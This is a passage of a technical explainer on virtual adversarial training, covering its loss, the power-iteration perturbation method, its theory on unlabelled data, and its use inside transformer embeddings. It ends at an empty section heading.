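# Virtual adversarial training: smoothing a model without labels, and applying it inside transformer text models

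## Background: classifiers, smoothness and how a transformer reads text

Virtual adversarial training (VAT) trains a machine-learning model so that small changes to its input cause only small changes in its prediction. For each training input, an algorithm looks for the small perturbation that most changes the model's current prediction, and training then adjusts the model so that this perturbation changes the prediction less. This doesn't require correct answers, so it also works on unlabelled data. *Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training* (Miyato, Maeda and colleagues, 2015) introduced the method and tested it on small image datasets. Researchers have since applied it to text models, including transformers, the neural networks behind current chatbots. A text model receives a list of integers, which can't be changed slightly the way pixel values can, so the perturbation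 has to be applied deeper in the network. Whether the resulting smoothness protects a language model against hostile text that people actually type is a separate question.

### What a classifier outputs

A classifier takes an input $x$, such as the pixel values of an image, and assigns a probability to each possible label $y$. These probabilities form the model's output distribution, $p(y \mid x, \theta)$, where $\theta$ stands for all the adjustable numbers in the model, its parameters. A neural network first computes a raw score $z_k$ for each label, called a logit, and the softmax function then turns the scores into positive numbers that sum to one:

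$$p(y=k \mid x, \theta) = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

*Behind the pipeline*, a tutorial from Hugging Face, a company that distributes open models, runs a sentiment classifier on the sentence "I've been waiting for a HuggingFace course my whole life." The classifier produces logits of −1.5607 for "negative" and 1.6123 for "positive", which softmax turns into probabilities of 0.0402 and 0.9598.

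Training needs a measure of how bad a prediction is, usually the cross-entropy loss, $J(\theta, x, y) = -\log p(y \mid x, \theta)$, where $y$ is the correct label. For the example sentence, the loss is about 0.04 if the correct label is "positive" and about 3.2 if it is "negative". Gradient descent lowers the loss by repeating the update $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla_\theta J$, where $\eta$ is a small step size and the gradient $\nabla_\theta J$ lists how fast the loss changes with each parameter.

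Backpropagation, the algorithm that computes this gradient, works backwards from the loss through every operation in the network. It can just as well continue to the input and return $\nabla_x J$, which lists how fast the loss changes with each input value while the parameters stay fixed. Logistic regression, the simplest two-class model, makes the contrast easy to see. There $p = 1/(1+e^{-(w \cdot x + b)})$ is the probability of class 1, and for an example whose correct label is 1:

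$$\nabla_w J = -(1-p)\,x, \qquad \nabla_x J = -(1-p)\,w$$

Training improves the weights by moving them in the direction opposite to $\nabla_w J$. To make the prediction wrong, an attacker keeps the weights fixed and moves $x$ along $\nabla_x J$, which here is the direction opposite to $w$.

### Measuring a change in prediction

The loss compares a prediction with a correct label. Saying how far a perturbation has moved a prediction takes a comparison between two distributions, and VAT's usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

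$$\mathrm{KL}[p \,\|\, q] = \sum_k p_k \log \frac{p_k}{q_k}$$

Suppose a two-class model outputs (0.9, 0.1) on a clean input and (0.6, 0.4) after a small perturbation. With natural logarithms the divergence is

$$0.9 \ln\frac{0.9}{0.6} + 0.1 \ln\frac{0.1}{0.4} \approx 0.365 - 0.139 = 0.226$$

Both predictions favour the same class, so an error count would not change. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, so it measures the difference and is useful as a training signal well before any label flips. It is not symmetric, and swapping the two distributions here gives 0.311. VAT puts the clean prediction first.

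The cross-entropy between two distributions, $-\sum_k p_k \log q_k$, equals the KL divergence plus a term that depends only on $p$. As long as $p$ stays fixed, the two have the same gradient, so it makes little difference which one a paper uses. In *Virtual Adversarial Training*, Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2017) write their equations for a general divergence and give cross-entropy as an example.

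### Overfitting, smoothness and unlabelled data

A model overfits when it fits its training data almost perfectly but does worse on new inputs. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) reports a mild case on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Enlarging a network from 240 to 1,600 units per layer raised its test error from 0.94% to 1.14%.

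Regularisation means steering training away from such solutions, often by adding a penalty to the loss. A common penalty discourages large weights. Its effect on a deep network's output is hard to predict because, as Miyato and colleagues point out, the effect of changing one layer's weights depends on the weights in the others. They prefer to penalise the output distribution directly wherever it changes sharply with the input, on the assumption that nearby inputs should usually get similar predictions.

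The smoothness assumption does not depend on labels, which makes semi-supervised learning possible, where a model trains on some labelled examples and often far more unlabelled ones. A textbook chapter, *Introduction to Semi-Supervised Learning* (2006), gives a version of the assumption for this setting: if two points are close together in a region where data are dense, their outputs should be close too. If this holds along a chain of neighbours, the whole cluster should share one label, so a single labelled point could determine the labels of thousands of unlabelled ones.

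Equivalently, the boundary between classes should run through regions with little data. The chapter's example is telling handwritten zeros from ones. A shape on the boundary would probably look like a very elongated zero, which people seldom write. Unlabelled digits show where these sparse regions are, though not which side of the boundary is "zero".

Unlabelled data only give information about the distribution of inputs, $p(x)$, so they help a classifier only if $p(x)$ is informative about $p(y \mid x)$, which the classifier has to estimate. Otherwise, according to *Introduction to Semi-Supervised Learning*, they bring no improvement and can even make predictions worse. Whether unlabelled data help also depends on how "close" is defined. Mey and Loog note that it could mean a small Euclidean distance or membership of the same cluster. For images, a tiny Euclidean distance is a fairly safe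 choice, since a change that small rarely turns one object into another. Text offers no such obvious choice, because inserting the word "not" is a small edit that can reverse the correct label.

### Adversarial training with labels

VAT grew out of an earlier method that uses labels. Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that image classifiers, including the best of the time, misclassify pictures after changes too small for a person to notice. Goodfellow and colleagues attributed these errors to the networks being close to linear. If a unit computes $w \cdot x$ from $n$ input values, and each value can change by at most $\epsilon$, the output changes most when every value shifts by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign. The output then changes by $\epsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average size of a weight. With 1,000 inputs, weights of size 0.1 and $\epsilon = 0.01$, the change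 is 1. If the signs of the shifts were random, their effects would mostly cancel, and the typical change would be about 0.03.

For a deep network the same reasoning applies to a linear approximation of the loss. Write $g = \nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)$ for its gradient with respect to the input. Then a small perturbation $r$ changes the loss by roughly $g \cdot r$. The $r$ that makes this largest depends on how one measures the length of a perturbation:

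- If no single coordinate may move by more than $\epsilon$, the answer is $r = \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g)$, which Goodfellow and colleagues call the fast gradient sign method.
- If the Euclidean length may not exceed $\epsilon$, the answer is $r = \epsilon\, g / \lVert g \rVert_2$, a step of length $\epsilon$ straight along the gradient.

In both cases $\epsilon$ is the radius, the largest size a perturbation may have, and one backward pass through the network is enough to find $r$. Adversarial training then mixes the ordinary loss with the loss at the perturbed input, under the original label:

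$$\tilde{J}(\theta, x, y) = \alpha J(\theta, x, y) + (1-\alpha)\, J\big(\theta,\ x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)),\ y\big)$$

Goodfellow and colleagues set $\alpha = 0.5$ and recomputed the perturbations throughout training so they always targeted the current model. On MNIST, this lowered the smaller network's test error from 0.94% to 0.84%, and the larger network, which had overfitted, reached an average of 0.782%. The gain is real but modest for a regularisation method. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, had reached 0.79% when combined with another method.

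The effect on robustness was much larger, with the error on adversarial examples falling from 89.4% to 17.9%. However, the test was lenient because it used the same one-step attack as the training, and the trained network's average confidence was still 81.4% when it misclassified an adversarial example. Training on random noise gave almost no protection against this attack. Networks trained on random perturbations of the same maximum size per pixel still misclassified 86.2% or 90.4% of the adversarial examples, depending on the type of noise. The direction of the perturbation therefore mattered far more than its size for the MNIST network.

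The formula requires the correct label $y$. Without it, there is no loss to increase and so no gradient to follow. VAT therefore uses the model's current prediction in place of the label.

### From text to hidden states

All of this assumes an input that can be changed by a small amount. A transformer converts text into numbers that can be changed this way in a few steps, which *Formal Algorithms for Transformers* (Phuong and Hutter, 2022) sets out in pseudocode. The example here is the sentence "I hate this so much!", also from the Hugging Face tutorial.

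A tokeniser first cuts the text into tokens, which are common words, pieces of rarer words and punctuation marks. It then replaces each token with its token index, the integer that identifies it in a fixed vocabulary. The example becomes 101, 1045, 5223, 2023, 2061, 2172, 999, 102. The first and last integers mark the start and end of the sequence, and the six between them stand for the five words and the exclamation mark. The integers are only labels, so words with nearby indices are not necessarily similar.

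Next comes a lookup. The model holds a matrix $W_e$ with one column of real numbers for each vocabulary entry, and the index picks out a column. This column is the token's embedding. The model adds a second vector that encodes the token's position in the sequence, since without it the order of the words would be lost:

$$e_t = W_e[:, x_t] + W_p[:, t]$$

In the sentiment classifier each of these vectors has 768 numbers. The embedding is the first continuous quantity in the whole process.

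The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer takes in one vector per token and puts out one vector per token, of the same length, and the vector that a token has after a given layer is its hidden state. Inside a layer two things happen. Attention lets tokens exchange information: the layer computes a query vector $q$ for the token it is updating, and a key $k_s$ and a value $v_s$ for every token $s$ in view, and then forms the weights

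$$\alpha_s = \frac{\exp(q \cdot k_s / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_u \exp(q \cdot k_u / \sqrt{d})}$$

where $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors. It adds the weighted sum $\sum_s \alpha_s v_s$, after a further linear map, to the token's current vector. In practice several such attention computations run side by side. After that a small feed-forward network processes each token's vector separately and adds its result as well. Layer normalisation, which controls the mean and variance of each vector, keeps the numbers in a reasonable range.

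*Demo of Logits and Embeddings from a Language Model*, a Calvin University notebook for students, counts 13 sets of hidden states in a 12-layer model because it includes the embeddings that enter the first layer. This count suits perturbation methods because backpropagation can compute the gradient of the loss with respect to any of the 13 sets, as it does for the pixels of an image. Every operation after the embedding lookup is differentiable almost everywhere.

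An output layer at the end of the stack turns hidden states into logits, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities. For "I hate this so much!" the logits are 4.1692 and −3.3464, so the probability of "negative" is 0.9995.

### Encoders and next-token predictors

That sentiment classifier is a small relative of BERT, an encoder from Google. In an encoder, every token can attend to every other token, before or after it. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) describe in *BERT* a base version with 12 layers, hidden states of 768 numbers and a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens. They first trained it on unlabelled text by selecting 15% of the tokens, hiding most of those, and having the model predict the originals from the words around them. To turn the trained model into a classifier, they added a single new matrix that maps the final hidden state of the opening marker to one logit per label, then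 trained all the parameters together on labelled examples.

Chatbots use the other main design, the decoder, in which a token can attend only to itself and the tokens before it. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) notes that "large language model" has mainly meant a decoder-only model since ChatGPT took off at the end of 2022. As *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes, such a model outputs a distribution over the entire vocabulary for the next token at each position, and training applies the loss at each position using the actual next token as the label. To write text, the model picks a token from the last distribution, appends it to the sequence and runs again.

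Devlin and colleagues describe their base model, an encoder, and OpenAI's first GPT, a decoder of the same size, as nearly identical in architecture apart from the attention pattern, but smoothing them differs. An encoder with a classification head outputs one distribution over a handful of labels, so a single KL divergence measures the change in its prediction. A decoder outputs a distribution over tens of thousands of tokens at every position, so the practitioner has to choose which positions to count. In an encoder, a change to one token's embedding can also affect every other token from the first layer on, whereas in a decoder it can affect only that position and the ones after it.

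## How the worst-case perturbation is defined without labels

In their 2017 paper, Miyato and colleagues start from an ideal objective, in which the perturbation moves the prediction away from $q(y \mid x)$, the true distribution of labels for the input $x$. Since $q$ is unknown for an unlabelled input, they replace it with the model's own prediction $p(y \mid x, \hat\theta)$, where $\hat\theta$ is the parameters at the current training step. This prediction is the virtual label that gives the method its name.

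### The objective

The virtual adversarial perturbation is the vector of length at most $\epsilon$ that moves the prediction furthest from the virtual label:

$$r_{\text{vadv}} = \arg\max_{\lVert r \rVert_2 \le \epsilon} \mathrm{KL}\big[\,p(y \mid x, \hat\theta) \,\|\, p(y \mid x + r, \hat\theta)\,\big]$$

In practice an approximation finds it with about one extra backward pass. The smoothness penalty at $x$ is the divergence that this perturbation causes:

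$$\mathrm{LDS}(x, \theta) = \mathrm{KL}\big[\,p(y \mid x, \hat\theta) \,\|\, p(y \mid x + r_{\text{vadv}}, \theta)\,\big]$$

Training then minimises the labelled loss $\ell$ plus $\alpha$ times the average penalty:

$$\ell(\theta) + \frac{\alpha}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathrm{LDS}(x_i, \theta)$$

Here $N$ is the total number of training inputs, labelled and unlabelled. Labelled inputs contribute to both terms, but the penalty does not use their labels.

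The two founding papers give local distributional smoothness (LDS) opposite signs, but the training goal is the same. In the 2015 paper, Miyato and colleagues define LDS as minus the divergence and maximise the log-likelihood plus $\lambda$ times LDS, so a higher value means a smoother model. In the 2017 paper, LDS is the divergence itself, so a lower value means a smoother model.

### What the virtual label does

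In the penalty, only the perturbed prediction depends on $\theta$, so gradient descent treats the clean prediction as a fixed target, as it would a correct label. If the clean prediction is (0.9, 0.1) and the perturbed one is (0.6, 0.4), a gradient descent step on the penalty raises the probability of the first class at the perturbed input. If the gradient also ran through the clean prediction, training could reduce the penalty by making the model less confident on the clean input.

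In the 2015 paper, Miyato and colleagues hold the clean prediction fixed because this gave better generalisation in their experiments. They also ignore the derivative of $r_{\text{vadv}}$ with respect to $\theta$, which was so volatile that including it spoiled the regularisation. Oliver, Odena and colleagues (2018), in *Realistic Evaluation of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning Algorithms*, describe the fixed target as typical of consistency regularisation, the wider family of methods that train a model to give similar outputs for an input and a perturbed copy. The virtual label is constant only within one update, and the next update computes a new one.

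In logistic regression, only two perturbation directions matter, along the weight vector and against it. The adversarial perturbation uses the true label, so if that label is class 1, it always points against the weights, whatever the model predicts. The virtual adversarial perturbation doesn't use the label and points towards the decision boundary from whichever side the input lies on, as *Understanding and Improving Virtual Adversarial Training* (Kim, Choi and Kim, 2019) proved for small radii. For example, if an input has a logit of 2, the model gives class 1 a probability of 0.881. Shifting the logit by 1 towards the boundary produces a divergence of 0.067, compared with 0.041 for the same shift away from it.

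When the model classifies an input correctly, adversarial training with true labels and virtual adversarial training perturb it in the same direction. When the model is wrong, they perturb it in opposite directions. The true-label perturbation moves the input further into the wrong class's region, and training raises the probability of the correct label there. The virtual perturbation moves it towards the decision boundary, and training reinforces the wrong prediction.

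### Closed forms, and the relation to L2 regularisation

For linear regression the maximum has an exact formula. The model predicts a number, with a normal distribution of mean $\theta \cdot x$ and fixed variance $\sigma^2$. The KL divergence between two normal distributions of equal variance is the squared difference of their means divided by $2\sigma^2$. A perturbation $r$ shifts the mean by $\theta \cdot r$, which is largest when $r$ lies along $\theta$:

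$$\max_{\lVert r \rVert_2 \le \epsilon} \frac{(\theta \cdot r)^2}{2\sigma^2} = \frac{\epsilon^2 \lVert \theta \rVert_2^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

This has the same form as L2 regularisation, the common penalty on the squared length of the weight vector. The input $x$ no longer appears in the formula, so the penalty is the same for every input and unlabelled data do not change it.

For logistic regression, Miyato and colleagues obtain an approximation for small perturbations. With $p$ for the predicted probability of class 1, and the sign that makes it a penalty, it is

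$$\tfrac{1}{2}\, p(1-p)\, \epsilon^2 \lVert \theta \rVert_2^2$$

The new factor $p(1-p)$ makes the positions of the unlabelled inputs matter. It equals 0.25 on the decision boundary and 0.0099 where $p = 0.99$, so an input on the boundary weighs about 25 times as much as one that the model classifies with 99% confidence.

The contrast with L2 regularisation is much starker under the exact divergence. Suppose the weight vector has length 20, so the prediction changes very steeply at the boundary, and the radius $\epsilon$ is 0.5. An input at distance 1 from the boundary has a penalty of about 0.00005, while an input at distance 0.25 has a penalty of about 4.9. A steep change in prediction adds almost nothing to the penalty if it happens well beyond $\epsilon$ from the data. L2 regularisation would penalise the long weight vector in either case.

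Both closed forms contain $\epsilon^2$, which the objective multiplies by $\alpha$, so doubling the radius $\epsilon$ has the same effect as quadrupling $\alpha$. Miyato and colleagues show that this holds approximately for other models when the radius is small. They kept $\alpha = 1$ in all their benchmark experiments and tuned only $\epsilon$. At larger radii, $\epsilon$ and $\alpha$ are not interchangeable, because $\epsilon$ also determines which inputs the boundary must avoid.

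Linear regression also shows why the penalty is called parametrisation invariant. Replacing $\theta$ with $\theta^3$, each entry cubed, gives the same family of models. With one input variable and a slope of 8, $\theta$ is 8 in the original version and 2 in the cubed version. The L2 penalty is 64 in the original and 4 in the cubed version, although the predictions are identical. VAT's penalty is $32\epsilon^2/\sigma^2$ in both, because it depends only on the predictions. More generally, any one-to-one change of parameters leaves the best output distribution under VAT's objective unchanged.

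The invariance does not extend to the inputs. Multiplying every pixel value by ten makes the same $\epsilon$ a tenth as large relative to the images. Oliver and colleagues used a radius of 6 on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and a radius of 1 on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs. They think the difference probably comes from how they normalised the two datasets.

### A demonstration in two dimensions

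To show the effect on unlabelled data, Miyato and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer of 50 units on 8 labelled and 1,000 unlabelled points generated in the plane. At first the network gave different labels to points in the same cluster. The penalty was high for points along the boundary, which still ran through the data after 10 updates. As training continued, the boundary moved off the points, and the network predicted one label throughout each cluster.

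The closed form for logistic regression suggests why. Points near the boundary produce most of the penalty, and moving the boundary into an empty region removes it. The labelled points determine which label each side gets. Miyato and colleagues compare the process to label propagation, an older algorithm that passes labels from labelled points to nearby unlabelled ones.

Kim and colleagues turn this argument into a theorem. They consider the classifiers whose decisions change least under small perturbations and choose the one with the fewest errors on labelled data. If few inputs lie near the true boundary, the probability that this classifier fails to agree with the best possible one on nearly all inputs shrinks exponentially with the number of labels. The theorem concerns an idealised objective that counts changed decisions under every perturbation in the ball. VAT replaces the count with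 a divergence and the ball with a single direction, so that gradient descent can optimise the objective.

### Constant classifiers and wrong virtual labels

A classifier that gives every input the same prediction has a penalty of zero. In the 2015 experiments, the untrained network's predictions were almost uniform, so the penalty started near zero. It then rose during training, slowly with VAT and quickly without it. Miyato and colleagues warn that a small penalty does not guarantee a good boundary, since strong L2 regularisation or dropout can also shrink the penalty by flattening the model everywhere, which reduces accuracy.

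The labelled loss is therefore essential to VAT's objective, though another constraint could rule out the constant solution instead. In *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data*, Wei, Shen and colleagues (2020) study a version without labels, in which the classifier must predict every class often enough. Under their assumptions, the classifier recovers the true groups but not their names, so it could separate cats from dogs without identifying which group is cats.

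Wrong virtual labels are a more serious problem. The penalty depends only on the clean and perturbed predictions, so training smooths the model around a wrong prediction as strongly as around a correct one. Miyato and colleagues argue that the substitution is "not necessarily naive", because the model's prediction should be close to the true distribution when there are many labelled examples. That is reasonable, but the argument is weakest when labels are few and unlabelled data is plentiful, which is when VAT is most attractive. It also can't explain their own demonstration, which used only 8 labels. The model's early predictions split the clusters, so some virtual labels must have been wrong, yet training corrected them.

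A better explanation is that correct neighbours outweigh wrong ones. Wei and colleagues prove a result of this kind for pseudolabels, which are labels that an earlier model predicted for unlabelled data. A new classifier learns to match them while keeping its predictions consistent between neighbouring inputs. The main assumption, called expansion, is that any sufficiently small part of a class has a neighbourhood with at least $c$ times that part's probability. A patch of wrong pseudolabels then borders on a larger region of correct ones. A consistent classifier that copied the wrong labels would disagree with more of the correct labels around them, so correcting the patch fits the pseudolabels better overall.

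The theorem requires that fewer than a third of the pseudolabels in each class are wrong and that $c$ is greater than 3. The new classifier's error is then at most

$$\frac{2}{c-1}\,\mathrm{Err}_{\text{pseudo}} + \frac{2c}{c-1}\,\mu$$

where $\mathrm{Err}_{\text{pseudo}}$ is the error rate of the pseudolabels and $\mu$ bounds the share of inputs that lie within reach of another class. If 15% of the pseudolabels in every class are wrong and $c = 6$, the bound is 6% plus $2.4\mu$.

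This supports the mechanism but does not guarantee that it works for VAT. The theorem assumes fixed pseudolabels, while virtual labels are probabilities that change with every update. It also concerns the best solution of an idealised objective, which gradient descent may not find. The correction also requires the model to classify neighbouring points correctly. If the model misclassifies a whole isolated cluster that contains no labelled point, none of the cluster's points lie near the decision boundary, so the penalty there is close to zero and nothing in the objective corrects the error.

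Researchers still use the penalty to counter label noise. *CPDA* (2026) transfers time-series classifiers from labelled source data to unlabelled target data. It applies VAT's penalty to both datasets to reduce the effect of wrong pseudolabels.

### When no gap separates the classes

All of these arguments depend on the true boundary running through a sparse region. Suppose instead that the inputs are spread evenly over a line from 0 to 1 and the true boundary is at 0.5. Wherever a model places its boundary in the interior, about the same number of inputs lie within $\epsilon$ of it, so the unlabelled data don't favour 0.5. The penalty falls if the boundary moves off either end, where the model predicts the same class for every input. Only the labelled loss opposes this, and with few labels it may not be enough to keep the boundary at 0.5.

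Even when there is a gap between the classes, the radius has to suit it. Suzuki and Sato (2020), in *Adversarial Transformations for Semi-Supervised Learning*, trained VAT on two interlocking half-moons, each with 10 labelled and 30 unlabelled points. With a small radius, the boundary cut through a moon, because VAT does not link the predictions at points more than $2\epsilon$ apart unless other points lie between them. When the radius was large, perturbations crossed from one moon into the other, and VAT could not make the predictions consistent. They addressed this by perturbing points along the moons, but acknowledge that in this toy problem doing so amounted to using the label information.

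The unlabelled data may also contain classes that the labelled data lack. Oliver and colleagues trained classifiers for six kinds of animal in CIFAR-10, with 400 labels per class, and varied how many of the classes in the unlabelled data were among those six. When the mismatch was large enough, adding unlabelled data could give worse results than using none. They did not retune the methods for this test, so retuning might avoid some of the harm. But VAT would still give an unlabelled image of a truck a virtual label over the six animal classes, and smooth the prediction around it as it does for any other image.

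### The added entropy term

The smoothness penalty does not discourage indecision. A model that predicts (0.5, 0.5) throughout a cluster is perfectly smooth there. For their experiments on SVHN and CIFAR-10, Miyato and colleagues therefore added the average entropy of the predictions:

$$-\frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \sum_k p(y{=}k \mid x_i, \theta)\, \log p(y{=}k \mid x_i, \theta)$$

Entropy measures how uncertain a distribution is. It is 0.693 for (0.5, 0.5), 0.325 for (0.9, 0.1) and 0.056 for (0.99, 0.01), so minimising it makes predictions more confident. Grandvalet and Bengio (2004) proposed this in *Semi-supervised Learning by Entropy Minimization* as a way to learn from unlabelled data.

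A network can easily minimise the entropy term alone without learning a useful boundary. On a half-moon problem, Oliver and colleagues found that a network trained with entropy minimisation became extremely confident at every point after 1,000 steps, while its boundary still cut through the unlabelled data. A flexible network can do this by enlarging its logits and bending the boundary around individual points. VAT penalises such a boundary because it passes within $\epsilon$ of the data, and VAT found the correct boundary on the same problem.

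Shu, Bui and colleagues (2018), in *A DIRT-T Approach to Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, combined the two terms for this reason and tested what VAT contributed. They trained on a labelled source dataset and an unlabelled target dataset, with another term to align the two datasets. Removing VAT's penalty lowered target accuracy from 73.3% to 66.8% for transfer from handwritten digits to house numbers, and from 94.5% to 83.1% in the opposite direction. The best result needed both terms in six of their seven tasks. *Learning from Limited and Imperfect Data* (2025) also combines them and gives the same reason, that entropy is an unreliable guide if predictions can change abruptly near the data.

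The entropy term does not correct wrong virtual labels, and it can reinforce them by raising the model's confidence in whichever class it already favours. *Virtual Adversarial Training in Feature Space to Improve Unsupervised Video Domain Adaptation* (2020) argues that this risk grows as labels become scarcer, and that VAT alone makes predictions more confident by moving the decision boundary away from the data. Adding the entropy term did not improve results in its video experiments. In image tests by Oliver and colleagues, the entropy term lowered VAT's error by 0.7 percentage points on CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels and by 0.3 points on SVHN with 1,000.

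## How the perturbation is computed: a zero gradient and one power iteration

Adversarial training finds its perturbation with a single step along the gradient of the loss at the clean input. The same step fails for VAT because the gradient it would follow is zero. Write $D(r)$ for the quantity that VAT maximises, the KL divergence between the clean prediction and the prediction at $x + r$. At $r = 0$ the two distributions are identical, so $D$ is at its minimum of zero, and a smooth function has zero gradient at a minimum. The calculation confirms it. Only the second distribution depends on $r$, which gives

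$$\nabla_r D(0) = -\sum_k p_k \nabla_x \log p_k = -\sum_k \nabla_x p_k = -\nabla_x 1 = 0$$

Suppose a logistic model gives class 1 a probability of 0.7, and the gradient of its logit with respect to two input values is $w = (3, 1)$. If the correct label is class 1, adversarial training follows the gradient $-0.3w = (-0.9, -0.3)$. With the virtual label (0.7, 0.3), this gradient is weighted by 0.7, giving $(-0.63, -0.21)$. Class 0 contributes $0.7w$ weighted by 0.3, or $(0.63, 0.21)$, so the two cancel. Rounding error might make the sum slightly different from zero, but scaling that error to length $\epsilon$ would give a perturbation in a meaningless direction.

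### The second-order approximation

Because the first-order term vanishes, the curvature of $D$ determines which small perturbation is worst. In both founding papers, Miyato and colleagues therefore use the second-order Taylor expansion:

$$D(r) \approx D(0) + \nabla_r D(0) \cdot r + \tfrac{1}{2}\, r^\top H r = \tfrac{1}{2}\, r^\top H r$$

Here $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of $D$ at $r = 0$. If the input has $I$ values, $H$ has $I$ rows and $I$ columns.

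$H$ is symmetric, so it has $I$ perpendicular eigenvectors of length 1. An eigenvector $u_i$ is a direction that $H$ stretches without turning, $H u_i = \lambda_i u_i$, and the eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ is the factor by which it stretches. None of the eigenvalues is negative, since $D$ has a minimum at zero. Let $\lambda_1$ be the largest. Any perturbation is a mixture $r = \sum_i a_i u_i$, and its divergence is

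$$\tfrac{1}{2}\, r^\top H r = \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_i \lambda_i a_i^2 \;\le\; \tfrac{1}{2} \lambda_1 \lVert r \rVert_2^2$$

The two sides are equal when $r$ lies along $u_1$, the dominant eigenvector. Within the radius $\epsilon$, the worst perturbation is therefore approximately $\epsilon u_1$, and the penalty is approximately $\tfrac{1}{2}\epsilon^2\lambda_1$. The closed forms for linear and logistic regression are special cases, with $\lambda_1 = \lVert\theta\rVert_2^2/\sigma^2$ and $\lambda_1 = p(1-p)\lVert\theta\rVert_2^2$ respectively.

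Computing the eigenvectors of $H$ directly takes time proportional to $I^3$. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so $H$ has 9.4 million entries and $I^3$ is about 29 billion. *Model-centric Data Manifold* (Grementieri and Fioresi, 2021) gives an input size of 150,528 for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Storing $H$ for one such image in 32-bit numbers would take about 90 gigabytes, and VAT needs a new $H$ for every input at every update.

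### Power iteration

Power iteration finds $u_1$ without computing the other eigenvectors. It starts from a random unit vector $d$, multiplies it by $H$, rescales the result to length 1 and repeats. If the start is $d = \sum_i c_i u_i$, then after $K$ multiplications, before rescaling, it has become

$$H^K d = \sum_i c_i \lambda_i^K u_i$$

Each multiplication shrinks the second component relative to the first by a factor of $\lambda_2/\lambda_1$, so $d$ turns towards $u_1$. This fails only if $c_1 = 0$, meaning the starting vector is exactly perpendicular to $u_1$, which has probability zero for a random start.

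The method never needs $H$ itself, only the product $Hd$. Zhao, Fletcher and colleagues (2018), in *The Adversarial Attack and Detection under the Fisher Information Metric*, used the same dominant eigenvector to attack trained image classifiers and timed several ways of finding it. On CIFAR-10, a full eigendecomposition took 1.49 seconds and power iteration took 0.28 seconds. On ImageNet, the full decomposition was intractable, and power iteration took 48 seconds because they built $Hd$ from a separate gradient for each of the 1,000 classes. Sampling about a fifth as many classes from the model's prediction cut the time to about 3 seconds.

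### Replacing the Hessian with one gradient

VAT obtains $Hd$ from a single gradient, however many classes there are. The Hessian describes how the gradient of $D$ changes as $r$ moves away from zero, so a finite difference between two nearby gradients approximates its product with $d$. For a small number $\xi$,

$$Hd \approx \frac{\nabla_r D(\xi d) - \nabla_r D(0)}{\xi} = \frac{\nabla_r D(\xi d)}{\xi}$$

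The second gradient is the one that is always zero. The fact that ruled out the one-step method now saves a backward pass. The division by $\xi$ also drops out, because power iteration rescales the result anyway. One iteration is therefore

$$d \leftarrow \frac{\nabla_r D(\xi d)}{\lVert \nabla_r D(\xi d) \rVert_2}$$

With a single iteration, this looks almost the same as the one-step method of adversarial training, except that VAT takes the gradient at a point a small step away from the input in a random direction.

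In 1994, Pearlmutter published an exact way to compute $Hd$. Miyato and colleagues chose not to use it in 2015 because it was awkward to implement in some software of the time.

In theory $\xi$ should be as small as possible, but rounding sets a lower limit. Miyato and colleagues used $\xi = 10^{-6}$ in all their 2017 experiments. A typical entry of a unit vector with 3,072 entries is about 0.018, so this $\xi$ changes each pixel value by about $2 \times 10^{-8}$. Just below 1, neighbouring 32-bit numbers are $6 \times 10^{-8}$ apart, so a pixel value there would not change. Values closer to zero have finer spacing, which is presumably why the setting worked. Shadow, an open-source library for semi-supervised learning, uses $\xi = 1$ by default, and according to its documentation, too small a value can collapse the perturbation to length zero. The risk is greater with the 16-bit formats common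 in transformer training, which are much coarser.

Large values of $\xi$ seem to do little harm. Terjék (2019), in *Adversarial Lipschitz Regularization*, adapted the method to limit how steeply a network's output can change, mainly in image generators. Terjék used $\xi = 10$ in those generator experiments and saw no significant effect from changing it in any task. For a logistic model the reason is easy to see, because the gradient is

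$$\nabla_r D(r) = \big(p(x + r) - p(x)\big)\, w$$

where $p(x)$ is the probability of class 1. This lies along $w$ wherever one takes it, so the size of the offset makes no difference. In a deep network the gradient direction does vary with the offset, so Terjék's finding may not hold for every model.

### The algorithm

For each input $x$, one training update with $K$ power iterations goes as follows:

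1. Compute the clean prediction $p(y \mid x, \hat\theta)$ and store it as a constant. This is the virtual label.
2. Draw a random vector with one normally distributed entry per input value, and rescale it to length 1. This is $d$.
3. Compute the prediction at $x + \xi d$ and its divergence from the virtual label. Backpropagate to the input to get the gradient $g$, and replace $d$ with $g / \lVert g \rVert_2$. Do this $K$ times.
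4. Set $r_{\text{vadv}} = \epsilon d$ and treat it as a constant.
5. Compute the prediction at $x + r_{\text{vadv}}$ and its divergence from the virtual label. Backpropagate to the parameters.
6. Add $\alpha$ times this gradient to the gradient of the labelled loss, and update the parameters.

Algorithm 1 in the 2017 paper contains a misprint. Its third step sets $r_{\text{vadv}}$ to $g / \lVert g \rVert_2$, omitting the factor $\epsilon$ that equation 14 of the same paper includes. Following the printed version literally would fix the radius at 1 for every dataset, so tuning $\epsilon$ would have no effect. The 2015 version of the algorithm returns $\epsilon d$, and the code in CleverHans, a library of adversarial attacks, also multiplies by the radius after the last iteration.

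Step 4 of the list above treats $r_{\text{vadv}}$ as a constant, so the gradient does not pass through the perturbation. A complete derivative of the penalty would also include the effect of the parameters on $r_{\text{vadv}}$. Miyato and colleagues leave this part out because of the volatility they had reported in 2015, and because it takes a lot of computation and adds variance to the gradient.

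In theory, ignoring this part of the derivative should have little effect. If $r_{\text{vadv}}$ were the exact worst case, shifting it slightly along the sphere of radius $\epsilon$ would not change the divergence to first order, so the ignored part would be zero by Danskin's theorem. In practice, one power iteration from a random start does not find the exact worst case, so the ignored part is not zero. It also depends heavily on the random start, which is consistent with the volatility in the 2015 experiments.

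### Counting the passes

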